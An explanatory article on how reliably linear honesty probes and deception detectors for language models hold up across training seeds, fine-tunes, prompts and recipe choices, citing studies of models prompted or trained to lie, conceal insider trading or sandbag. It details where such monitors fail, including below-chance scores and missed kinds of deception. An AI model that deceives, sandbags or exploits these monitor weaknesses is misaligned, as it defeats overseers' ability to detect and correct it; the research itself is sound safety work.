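# How much honesty probes and deception detectors vary across training seeds, checkpoints and fine-tunes of one architecture

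## What is an honesty probe, and what counts as another seed?

An honesty probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal state to score whether the model is being truthful or deceptive. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long vector of numbers for the token, called an activation. Transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, pass a running sum of layer outputs from layer to layer. Most probes take their activations from this sum, which is called the residual stream. Probes are appealing because a model might write a harmless-looking answer while its activations still carry traces of the deception. They also require little extra computation, since the model computes the activations anyway. Probes are one kind of deception detector.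 Other kinds include methods that use only text or output probabilities.

Nearly every published honesty probe was tested on a single trained copy of one model. Training is partly random, so a second run with the same code and data would produce different weights. Researchers have studied whether a probe's results hold on new test data far more than whether they hold on a retrained copy of the model.

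Researchers can measure a detector's performance only where they know which responses are deceptive. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that the field currently lacks examples of strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something, that anyone can label with confidence. So developers validate detectors on substitutes, either a model prompted to lie or a model organism, which is a model deliberately trained to show a behaviour such as lying. They then apply the detector to another model, perhaps a later checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved at one point in training) or a new fine-tune, where they have no labels and so can't tell when it fails. This assumes that the validation result still holds after retraining, and a test on a single training run can't show how likely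 that is.

### Building a linear probe

A good example is the probe in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues built it at Apollo Research, an organisation that studies scheming in AI models. They used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta, and several later teams have copied their method.

Apollo built the probe from contrasting pairs of text, using a dataset that Zou and colleagues published in 2023. Each short factual statement appears twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest one. The statement, for example that the blue whale is the largest mammal, is the same both times, so its wording cannot reveal the label. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the probe in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge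 Elicitation* and count 306 such pairs.

The next step is to run the model over every text and save the residual-stream activation $h$ of each response token except the last five, at one chosen layer. Casademunt and colleagues used layer 22. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains that leaving out the last five tokens cuts the sentence off before the fact is complete, so the probe cannot simply learn whether the statement is true. It can still learn how the instruction affected the activations.

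Fitting comes next. A linear probe gives each coordinate of the activation a weight and adds the results up:

$$s(h) = w \cdot h + b$$

Logistic regression picks $w$ and $b$ by minimising

$$\sum_i \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i s(h_i)}\right) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

where $y_i$ is +1 for a token under the dishonest instruction and −1 for one under the honest instruction. The last term keeps the weights small, which matters when the activation has thousands of coordinates and the dataset a few hundred pairs. A simpler method skips the optimisation and takes the difference of class means: $w$ is the average deceptive activation minus the average honest one.

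The recipe scores a whole response by averaging $s(h)$ over its tokens, then flags the response as deceptive if the score exceeds a threshold. Apollo set the threshold so that 1% of the responses in Alpaca, a public set of ordinary chat exchanges, exceed it. This fixes the false positive rate, the share of non-deceptive responses wrongly flagged, at 1%, but only for chat that has nothing to do with deception.

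Researchers often report the AUROC, a measure that needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores above a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect ranking gives 1, random scoring gives 0.5, and a value near 0 means the honest response almost always scores higher.

### What Apollo's probe achieved

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the probe on settings much richer than the facts it was trained on, including a trading agent that conceals insider trading and a model that deliberately underperforms in a safety evaluation. Its AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999, and at the 1% threshold it caught 95–99% of deceptive responses.

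The AUROC has held up better than the catch rate. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce the published performance only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code, which set the threshold from the pooled scores of individual tokens instead of from response averages. Correcting this lowered the catch rate on Roleplaying, a test set in which the model plays characters who have a reason to lie, from 96% to 73.2%. Casademunt and colleagues got 86.7% on the same test set, with an AUROC of 0.963. When detectors are compared across runs, a difference in catch rate can therefore come from the threshold alone, even if the detectors rank the responses the same way.

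The probe also raises false alarms on honest text about deception. Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), a short summary of the work, reports that the probe fires far less on Alpaca chat than on honest responses in the deception scenarios, and concludes that it may partly detect "deception-related" text. For example, it fires on honest confessions of an earlier lie. Natarajan and colleagues found that a probe built with the same default prompts flagged harmless fiction, as well as a truthful answer from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson under pressure to protect the company. What the probe measures is therefore somewhat uncertain even on the model where it works best, and a new training run could change how much it responds to deception itself rather than to the topic of deception, without a noticeable change in the headline score.

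### Where chance enters

A random seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. In neural network training, it typically sets the initial weights (Bethard, 2022, *We need to talk about random seeds*). It may also determine which examples go into each batch and which units training temporarily switches off. A probe is also affected by randomness outside the model's training. The sources of randomness below are ordered from the smallest intervention to the largest.

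The smallest source of variation is numerical rounding when the model runs. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the last digits of the result. That order depends on the hardware and on how many requests the server processes together. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, found that such differences moved the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model by up to 9%, even though the model always picked its most probable token. Rounding affects probes less when the text is fixed. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, tested sentiment and spam probes rather than honesty probes, and found that 0.076% of verdicts changed when the text was identical, compared with 12.9% when rounding had led the model to generate different text.

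The seed can also affect how the probe is fitted. Logistic regression with a weight penalty has one best solution for a given dataset, and the difference of means involves no search, so chance enters linear probes almost entirely through the data split, which determines the examples in the training set. Probes that contain a small neural network start from random weights and can reach different solutions. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) covers 100 seeds for each of several probes that detect misuse rather than dishonesty. Choosing the seed with the best validation result instead of a middling one lowered the loss (the error measure) on test data by a mean of 0.008 and a median of 0.003. Choosing a better probe architecture lowered it from 0.064 to 0.025.

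Fine-tuning continues training a pretrained model on a smaller, more specific dataset, and the fine-tuning seed affects the model's final weights. Two fine-tunes with different seeds start from the same pretrained weights and usually train on the same examples in a different order. If the method adds new parameters, those may also start from different random values.

The pretraining seed changes the most. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a general text corpus, and its seed sets both the initial weights and the order of the data. Repeating it is expensive, so few groups have done it. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 pretraining runs to an existing family of open models, bringing the total to ten seeds at each of five sizes. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), varying either the initial weights or the data order alone produced nearly as much spread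 in final loss as varying both. For a 300-million-parameter model, the standard deviation was 0.0082 when both varied, 0.0076 when only the weights varied and 0.0072 when only the order varied. Each figure is based on five models, so the small differences among them mean little.

Training amplifies tiny differences. According to *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021), changing a single initial weight by the smallest amount the machine can represent produced nearly as much variability as all other sources combined. The same seed therefore does not guarantee the same model. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), Chang, Kuo and colleagues pretrained one model again from its own seed on other hardware. The copies were barely more similar to the original in which jailbreak prompts worked on them than models from other seeds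 were. "Another seed" is therefore shorthand for another run, meaning another complete training of a model or fine-tune. The seed is only the part of a run's randomness that a researcher controls.

### What does not count as another seed

Researchers can defend their choice of prompt, training data, layer or model size, but as Bethard points out, there is no intuitive reason why one seed should be better than another. This distinction is easy to overlook in the probing literature because deliberate changes have large effects. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different settings on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. The wording of the honest and dishonest instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the set of facts. On Llama-3.3-70B, the instructions explained 71.0%.

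Cooney and colleagues swapped the training data of Apollo's probe for a more varied set. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest responses correctly identified, for which 0.5 is chance. The median across their models fell only slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81, but individual models changed a lot, in both directions. Qwen 3.5 27B fell from 0.95 to 0.82, while its close relative Qwen 3.6 27B rose from 0.84 to 0.92. If two laboratories report different results for "a deception probe", a difference in recipe is the first explanation to consider, and nobody can estimate the effect of random variation until the recipe is the same.

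Bethard also warns that varying only the seed gives a small and biased sample of the models that a method can produce. A probe that works across ten seeds might still fail after a modest change to the training data.

### Three meanings of "the probe generalises"

Suppose a probe works on one model and someone reports that it generalises to another. The report could rest on any of three tests.

Recipe replication means repeating the whole procedure on the second model, collecting new activations and fitting a new probe, and then comparing the scores. Cooney and colleagues did this with Apollo's recipe on more than thirty open-weight models prompted to lie, and balanced accuracy ranged from 0.64 to 0.95. Casademunt and colleagues' version reached an AUROC of 0.963 on Llama but 0.791 and 0.817 on the same test set with two Qwen3 models, even after they searched for the best instruction and layer.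 These models differ in maker, size and training data, so the spread shows how much a recipe's scores vary across different models but doesn't measure how much they vary across seeds.

Frozen transfer means fitting the probe once and applying it unchanged to the second model's activations. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) trains a truth probe on an unmodified model's activations, then uses it to score fine-tuned versions of that model without refitting. This saves a developer who updates a model often from refitting the probe each time. It assumes that the two models use their activation coordinates in roughly the same way, which is plausible for related models but has no basis for models that started from different random weights.

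Verdict agreement ignores overall scores and compares decisions case by case. For $N$ responses and two detectors whose verdicts are $d_1$ and $d_2$, it is

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[d_1(x_i) = d_2(x_i)\right]$$

the share of responses on which they decide alike. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) applies the same idea to fine-tuned language models, under the name consistency, next to the usual spread of overall scores. The two can come apart. If two detectors are each right 90% of the time, they may agree on every case or on as few as 80%, depending on whether they make the same mistakes.

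*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that a probe can pass one of these tests and fail another. Llama-3.1-8B had a secret bit and instructions to tell it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu fitted a truth probe on ally trials under a reference system prompt and froze it, then changed the system prompt and fitted a second probe on ally trials under the new one. Both probes classified held-out ally trials perfectly. On rival trials, the frozen probe had an AUROC of 0.986 and the refitted one 0.080, far below chance. If the new prompt stands in for a new model, frozen transfer succeeded and recipe replication failed, because several different probes could classify the ally trials equally well and the fit could find any of them. The model's weights never changed, so the experiment doesn't show how often a new seed would have the same effect.

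## Why can probes that score the same on one test disagree on another?

In Jayabahu's experiment, two truth probes classified the ally trials equally well but ranked the rival trials in nearly opposite orders. The general explanation is underspecification, which means that the training data and the score don't distinguish between several different solutions. Arbitrary details, such as the random seed, then determine which solution training produces.

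### Retraining with only the seed changed

The idea comes from work on image classifiers, medical models and early language models rather than on probes. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with an epidemic forecast. Early in an outbreak, infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is how long a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine this growth rate but not $\beta$ or $D$ separately. A disease that spreads quickly during a short illness can therefore fit the same early curve as one that spreads more slowly during a long illness, but the predicted peaks can differ by orders of magnitude. Which forecast the fitting procedure produces depends on the initial value of $D$.

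Other failures occur because the training data favor the wrong solution. A skin cancer classifier might rely on the ink that surgeons draw around suspicious lesions, because the ink predicts the diagnosis. Every retrained copy should then have the same fault. D'Amour and colleagues looked for faults that differ between copies. They retrained a model several times, changing only something arbitrary such as the seed, and confirmed that the copies scored almost the same on ordinary test data. They then ran every copy on stress tests, which use inputs that differ from the training data in a chosen way. Scores that vary much more on the stress tests are evidence of underspecification, especially if the ordinary scores don't predict which copies do well on them.

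One case study used 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. Their accuracy on ordinary photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, their accuracy averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. The copies' accuracy on the ordinary photographs was only weakly related to their accuracy on the pixelated ones.

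Another case study used BERT, an early language model. The team pretrained it with five seeds and fine-tuned each of the five models with 20 more, which gave 100 models that rate how similar two sentences are. Every model's ratings had a correlation with human ratings between 0.87 and 0.90. The stress test measured whether a model rated a sentence about a doctor, for example, as closer to the same sentence about a man or about a woman. The correlation between this gender gap and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models, and both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed affected it. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress-test result describes one trained model, and that claims about an architecture or a training method need several seeds. By the same reasoning, a deception probe's result on one model describes only that model.

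### The model and the probe can each be underspecified

A language model's training constrains its outputs much more tightly than its activations. Two runs could answer questions equally well but differ in how strongly, or at which layer, their activations separate true statements from false ones. The probe's training is also ambiguous, because its labelled examples may fit more than one property of the activations.

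Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name was Bob. They then trained probes only on the Alice prompts, where the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could learn either. In the middle layers, the probes mostly kept tracking the correct answer on Bob prompts, and the best method recovered 89% of the AUROC gap between untruthful and truthful contexts. In later layers the outcome was harder to predict. A probe trained on ambiguous labels therefore won't necessarily learn the wrong property.

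Negation causes a similar ambiguity. If every training statement is affirmative, a probe might learn a general truth direction, or it might learn one that ranks affirmative statements correctly and negated statements backwards. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), the direction that reverses under negation explained about 0.38 of the truth-related variation in activations at layer 7, while the general direction explained 0.1. By the middle layers, the general direction explained more.

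Disagreement between probes may depend on the language model as well as on the training examples. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that successful transfer from affirmative to negated statements depends more on the language model than on the kind of probe. If so, the same examples might produce probes that generalise differently on two training runs of the language model. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) found that probes decoded the truth of negated statements perfectly or almost perfectly in every model, but several base models were poor at judging the same statements until later training turned them into assistants. Truth can therefore be readable from the activations even when one way of reading it fails.

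### A worked example with two features

A small invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose each activation has just two features: $t$, which carries the truth, and $a$, which carries the answer the situation calls for. In training, both average +2 when the label is "true" and −2 when it is "false", with independent noise of standard deviation 1. At test, the situation calls for a lie, so the averages have opposite signs, and a "true" label goes with +2 on $t$ and −2 on $a$.

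A linear probe is a direction in this plane. At an angle $\theta$ from the truth axis, its score is

$$s = t\cos\theta + a\sin\theta$$

The noise in $s$ has standard deviation 1 at every angle, so only the gap between the two class averages matters. In training the gap is $4(\cos\theta + \sin\theta)$, and at test it is $4(\cos\theta - \sin\theta)$. For normally distributed scores, the AUROC is $\Phi(\text{gap}/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives:

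| Angle from the truth axis | Training AUROC | Test AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0° (truth only) | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| 30° | 0.9999 | 0.85 |
| 45° | 0.99997 | 0.50 |
| 60° | 0.9999 | 0.15 |
| 90° (prescribed answer only) | 0.998 | 0.002 |

The probes at 30 and 60 degrees have the same training AUROC, and more data of the same kind would never separate them. At test, one works fairly well and the other ranks most pairs backwards. The 45-degree probe has the best training score but is useless at test. The pure truth probe scores slightly lower in training than the mixtures because it ignores a feature that helps there. A researcher who chose among these probes by validation score would reject the only one that keeps working.

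A seed could change a linear probe's angle by changing the model, even though fitting the probe to given examples involves almost no chance. Suppose two runs use the same recipe and examples, and the probe fitting involves no chance at all. One run separates truth more strongly, with averages of ±2 on $t$ and ±1.15 on $a$, while the other has these values swapped. The difference of means then points about 30 degrees from the truth axis in the first run and about 60 degrees in the second. Both probes have a training AUROC above 0.999, but their test AUROCs are about 0.95 and 0.05. These numbers are invented, so they don't show how often real runs differ this much.

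### Perfect aliasing

Jayabahu's game produces this ambiguity in real models. On ally trials the model should report the secret bit truthfully, so the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same label on every example, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. A "truth probe" and a "prescribed-answer probe" fitted on ally trials are therefore the same probe.

On rival trials the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the true bit. Swapping the two labels makes every correctly ranked pair of examples a wrongly ranked one, so for any probe fitted on ally trials

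$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{answer}} = 1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}$$

on rival trials. This follows from the labels alone, whatever the model does. A probe with an AUROC of 0.080 for truth has an AUROC of 0.920 for the prescribed answer. A result far below chance is therefore no evidence that the model has lost or hidden the truth. The probe still separates the two kinds of trial well, though in the wrong order.

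Fitting the probe on examples in which the two labels disagree solves the problem. Jayabahu used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding chosen behaviour, to make Gemma-2-9B deceive rivals, and the model lied on every rival trial tested. At its final layer, probes fitted on ally trials had a mean AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials. Probes fitted on both kinds of trial, labelled with the true bit, reached 1.000. An equal mixture has the same effect in the two-feature example, because the prescribed answer averages to zero in both classes and the class means then differ along the truth axis.

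This result is a limited guide to building detectors. The mixed probes had about twice as many training examples, and Jayabahu didn't run a comparison with equal numbers. They also need labelled examples of deception, which a developer may not have for a model that nobody has caught lying. The prompt states the secret bit, so the probe may be reading a retained copy of the input instead of anything like a belief. In a variant where the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers, a mixed probe on Gemma stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 only in deeper layers, which is evidence against simple copying in that variant.

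The ambiguity also makes it risky to compare conditions by refitting the probe. The refitted score of 0.080 and the frozen score of 0.986 came from one of 14 alternative system prompts given to the same Llama model. Across all 14, refitted probes ranged from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials, while the single frozen probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. Under two of the prompts, the model lied to rivals at almost the same rate, 80.3% and 80.5%, yet the refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080. The frozen probe's results show that a change in the fitted direction is enough to explain most of the spread. A researcher who had only the refitted scores might instead conclude that one prompt had reversed how the model represents truth.

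A frozen probe isn't always the better choice. When Jayabahu applied mixed probes from the game with a stated bit unchanged to the game with an inferred bit, the AUROC fell as low as 0.282 on the reward-trained Gemma model, where refitted probes reached 1.000. Jayabahu recommends reporting frozen and refitted results side by side before treating a difference between conditions as a change in the model. The same advice makes sense for comparing training runs, if the runs are related closely enough for a frozen probe to be meaningful.

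### How much does aliasing explain?

Aliasing could plausibly explain some of the below-chance probe scores that other researchers have reported. Natarajan and colleagues rebuilt Apollo's probe with its default prompts on Gemma 2 9B and got an AUROC of 0.374 on one part of MASK, a benchmark whose prompts pressure a model to contradict what it knows. Probes trained directly on the evaluation datasets reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations usually held enough information to separate honest from deceptive responses. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the default probe may treat a truthful answer as deceptive when the model's role, such as a company spokesperson, calls for a lie. A probe that tracks the prescribed answer would behave similarly.

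The match is incomplete, though. This probe was trained to separate honest from dishonest instructions with the same statement inserted after each, so Jayabahu's argument about truth labels on compliant examples doesn't directly apply. The inversion is also weak. Reversing the probe's scores would raise the AUROC only to 0.626, whereas reversing Jayabahu's probe would raise it from 0.080 to 0.920. The probe could be mixing several properties, or working on some scenarios and failing on others. Training it on instructions about dishonesty under pressure instead raised the AUROC to 0.697, which is still far from reliable.

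A Google DeepMind study by Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tests the remedy more directly. The researchers trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate factual from non-factual answers to yes/no questions. When they told the model it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers, the probe scored the false answers as more factual than the true ones. Aliasing explains this well, since the factual answer in the probe's training data was also the one expected of the model.

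The team next added opposite-day examples to the training set, which removed one ambiguity and made the probe robust to that prompt, but did not make it reliable in general. In one test they replayed a scripted conversation in which the model makes increasingly strange claims about chakras and finally describes itself as a god. The probe scored basic science questions roughly as before, but on questions about chakras it again ranked the false answers above the factual ones. Lampinen and colleagues think the model's representations change to fit the role it is playing, in which case no fixed linear probe may be right in every context.

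Jayabahu also cites deception probes that scored below chance on average after reinforcement learning that never trained the model against the probe, but doesn't claim that aliasing caused the low scores.

### Possible variation and actual variation

Underspecification explains why retrained models can differ on a stress test, but not by how much. The scores of the 50 copies of ResNet-50 had a standard deviation of 2.4 percentage points on pixelated photographs and only 0.3 points on photographs with altered brightness. Both figures come from the same seeds and training data, and nobody could have predicted either from the ordinary test score.

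Ordinary retraining may also miss some of the solutions that fit the data. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, define the degree of underspecification by the share of candidate models that fit the training and validation data yet make different predictions on new kinds of input. (Predictive multiplicity is the related problem of conflicting predictions on ordinary data.) They note that starting from different random weights doesn't always produce significantly different models, so they add a penalty that forces the models to rely on different features. Disagreement under such a penalty shows that other solutions exist, but not that a new seed would find them. A handful of retrained models may also agree by luck, which makes the possible variation look smaller than it is. D'Amour and colleagues describe their sets of retrained models as a conservative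 indicator of underspecification.

Jayabahu's probe scores varied little between seeds in one experiment and widely in another. For reward-trained Gemma, the ally-fitted probes had AUROCs of 0.000, 0.010 and 0.006 across three separate training seeds. The runs agreed even though the ally labels left the probe's meaning completely open. This agreement is weaker evidence of stability than it looks, because an AUROC that close to zero has little room to vary. The spread was much larger for Qwen2.5-7B, which was prompted to lie and had no additional training. Its three seeds gave 0.205, 0.479 and 0.531. The model's weights were the same each time, so the seeds can only have changed which trials the experiment sampled, and with them the fitted probe and the test set. A spread between seeds is evidence about retraining only if the researcher also knows how much the probe varies on a single, unchanged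 model.

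## How much does a detector change when the model stays the same?

If a deception probe has an AUROC of 0.95 on one training run and 0.90 on the next, the difference could come from the model or from how the researcher fitted and tested the probe. Experiments on a single, unchanged model show how large a difference fitting and testing alone can produce, though several of them used probes for properties other than honesty.

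### A new seed for the probe

Logistic regression barely depends on its seed because its loss is convex. The function $\log(1+e^{-z})$ is convex in $z$, each example's $z$ is a linear function of the probe's weights, and a sum of convex functions is convex. Adding the penalty $\lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$ gives the loss a single minimum. The seed may set the optimizer's starting point, but the optimizer will reach that minimum if it runs long enough.

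A probe with a hidden layer has no such guarantee. Swapping two hidden units in a well-trained probe, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the function the probe computes, so the loss stays the same. If the loss were convex, the average of the old and new weights would do at least as well. But averaging makes the two units identical, which usually makes the probe worse. The loss therefore has several valleys, and the starting weights determine which one training reaches. Some valleys differ only by a swap and contain equivalent probes, but others contain probes that classify some inputs differently.

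*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind study, used 100 seeds to train probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks. Every training step used the whole training set, so the seed changed the starting weights but not the order of the examples. The test loss is a weighted error rate in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. For a linear probe that averages its score over all tokens, the median seed had a loss of 0.064 and the best had 0.061. For one non-linear design that relies on the highest-scoring tokens, the median was 0.076 and the best was 0.022.

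The variation between seeds also depends on the scoring rule. When the team took linear probes trained on average scores and used the peak of a moving average as the final score, the median loss was 0.084 and the best seed's loss was 0.047. Small differences between seeds presumably cancel out when a probe averages over a long prompt, but not when one short stretch of text determines the score.

Choosing the seed with the best validation result lowered the test loss by only 0.008 on average, whereas the best seed on the test data beat the median seed by about 0.021.

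The detector's architecture usually mattered more than its seed. The team describes the drop from 0.064 to 0.025 between two architectures as a comparison of median seeds, although the lowest median in its detailed statistics is 0.027. With either figure, the gain is several times the average gain from choosing a seed. But for the most seed-sensitive architecture, the median and best seeds differ by 0.054, which is more than the difference between those two architectures.

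The team repeated the sweep on the open model Gemma 2 9B with 12 public classification tasks, one of which was truthfulness. The best seed on the test data beat the median seed by an average of 0.011 AUROC. The linear probe gained the most, 0.014, which seems to contradict the argument from convexity. But the team had tuned its training settings for much larger probes, and its linear probe reached a median AUROC of only 0.814, compared with 0.944 for ordinary logistic regression. Training probably stopped before the loss reached its minimum, which would mean the starting point still affected the result.

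A linear probe can also depend on its seed if its loss isn't convex. Contrast-consistent search, an early method for finding a truth direction without labels, is an example. It shows the model each yes/no question twice, once with each answer, and trains a linear probe to assign the two versions probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ that minimise

$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term of the loss rewards probabilities that add up to one, and the second rewards confidence. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that a classifier for any yes/no property of the questions can achieve the lowest possible loss, even if the property is unrelated to truth.

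In one study, researchers trained probes on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, using 50 seeds that changed only the probes' starting weights. When they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each film review, many seeds produced a probe that identified the added word perfectly and ignored whether the review was positive. In a more natural test, the prompt described the general views of a character called Alice. On texts about companies, almost half of the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the correct answer.

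*What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* reports more stable results for the same method. On single datasets with no planted distraction, ten seeds produced roughly the same direction. But at least 20 mutually perpendicular directions also classified the statements well, so agreement across seeds did not mean the probe had found the only solution.

### A new sample of examples

For ordinary linear probes, most of the chance variation on a fixed model comes from the choice of training and test examples. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measures this variation for probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct, which is related to honesty but not the same. Across three random splits of the data, the standard deviation of the AUROC was below 0.02 for 10 of 11 models. When the probes were applied to a different dataset, the standard deviation rose to about 0.20 for two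 of the models. Three splits give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but a tenfold difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Deception datasets are often small, which makes the problem worse. In one independent test with Apollo's data, the AUROC ranged from 0.88 to 0.97 depending on the random seed used to split the examples. The validation set had only about 17 honest dialogues. By a standard approximation, an AUROC near 0.93 on a set of that size has a standard error of about 0.03, so sampling alone could account for most of the range. On a test set that small, a difference of 0.05 between two training runs would be weak evidence of a real change. If both probes score the same examples, a paired comparison can remove part of this noise.

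Resampling also changes a probe's direction. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports 200 refits of probes for moral categories, each on a random resample of the training data. The average cosine similarity between the refitted and original directions was 0.74 to 0.80 in the model's early layers and above 0.80 in the middle and late layers. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, and a value of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees.

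Such an angle may or may not matter. If the activations have covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the correlation between the scores of two probes $w_1$ and $w_2$ is

$$\frac{w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_2}{\sqrt{(w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_1)(w_2^\top \Sigma\, w_2)}}$$

Two probes can point in different directions and still rank responses almost identically if they differ only along dimensions where the activations hardly vary. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) supports this for truth probes within one model. Plain cosine similarity correlated at only 0.59 with how well such probes transferred between tasks in earlier work, whereas a version weighted by covariance predicted transfer almost perfectly. A low cosine similarity between probes fitted on two occasions therefore does not by itself show that the detector has changed.

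### Rounding in the model's arithmetic

Khatri measured a source of variation that remains when the model, the probe and the test examples are fixed. The study trained 768 sentiment and spam probes on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Each probe learned from activations computed with one batch size and number format, and Khatri then tested it on activations computed with others. Both settings change how the hardware rounds its results, but neither should affect the meaning of the text.

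When the probes read the last token of the prompt, only about one verdict in 1,300 changed. Accuracy never moved by more than 0.47 percentage points in 1,392 comparisons. When the runs used 32-bit numbers and differed only in batch size, none of 201,960 verdicts changed at any position.

Probes that read generated text were less stable. A language model's top two candidates for the next token often have nearly equal scores, so a rounding difference can change which one the model picks and therefore the text that follows. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, changing the batch size left 25% of generated texts with a different token by the twentieth step. Across all comparisons, 2.76% of the probes' verdicts at that step changed, nearly all of them on texts that had diverged. The rate was 0.15% where the texts matched. The ranking of examples hardly changed, and AUROC moved by at most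 0.0005.

Deception probes may be more sensitive to rounding. Khatri points out that safety monitors work on harder examples and at low false positive rates, so more of their scores may lie near the threshold. The study trained each probe only once, so the rounding effect can't be compared with variation across probe seeds.

The results support scoring the same stored text with every model when comparing training runs. If each model writes its own responses, a difference in verdicts could reflect the text instead of the activations. The drawback for deception research is that a false statement written by one model isn't necessarily a lie for another model that only reads it.

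### Choices in the recipe

Deliberate choices can change a deception probe much more than rounding does. Natarajan and colleagues varied four choices across their 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B: the pair of honest and dishonest instructions, the set of facts, the layer, and the tokens that the probe reads. They tested every probe on held-out responses from three deception datasets and calculated how much of the variance in AUROC each choice explained. For a choice with options $k$, the usual formula for this share is

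$$\frac{\sum_k n_k (\bar{a}_k - \bar{a})^2}{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2}$$

where $a_i$ is the AUROC of probe $i$, $\bar{a}$ is the overall average, and $\bar{a}_k$ is the average of the $n_k$ probes with option $k$. By this measure the instruction pair accounted for about 71% on both Gemma and Llama-3.3-70B. The layer, the facts and the tokens together accounted for less than 6% on Gemma and about 11% on Llama, and 23.6% of the variance on Gemma remained unexplained.

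These shares depend on which options the experiment included. The instructions varied widely, but the Gemma probes used only layers 20, 25 and 31 of a 42-layer model. Including very early layers would probably have raised the share attributed to layer choice. The unexplained share can include combinations of choices that work unusually well or badly together, so it isn't a measure of randomness. None of the 2,000 probes involved a retrained copy of Gemma, so the experiment provides no comparison between the effect of the instructions and the effect of a new training run.

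Some of the apparent advantage of a good instruction pair is also luck. Natarajan and colleagues tested 16 probes for different kinds of deception. They split each evaluation dataset in half ten times, chose the best probe on one half, and ranked all 16 on the other. The chosen probe came first again in 45% of cases, compared with 6.25% expected by chance, so the differences between the probes are only partly luck. Searching for the best instruction pair separately on each training run would add this selection noise to the comparison between runs, and using one pair for every run avoids it.

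### Another kind of lie

A probe with fixed weights can work well on one kind of deception and fail on another. Natarajan and colleagues' default probe had an AUROC of 0.984 on a dataset of simple persuasion games and 0.374 on one part of MASK. Its average over ten datasets was 0.689. The best single replacement raised the average to 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results raised it to 0.797.

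*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) reports that a probe trained on one deception dataset had AUROCs of 0.874 and 0.706 on two versions of an insider-trading scenario and 0.606 on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Probes trained on each target dataset reached 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869, despite using only 100 summary dimensions of the activations. The model's activations contained enough information to separate the classes, but the original probe had learned a direction that didn't generalize well to the other datasets.

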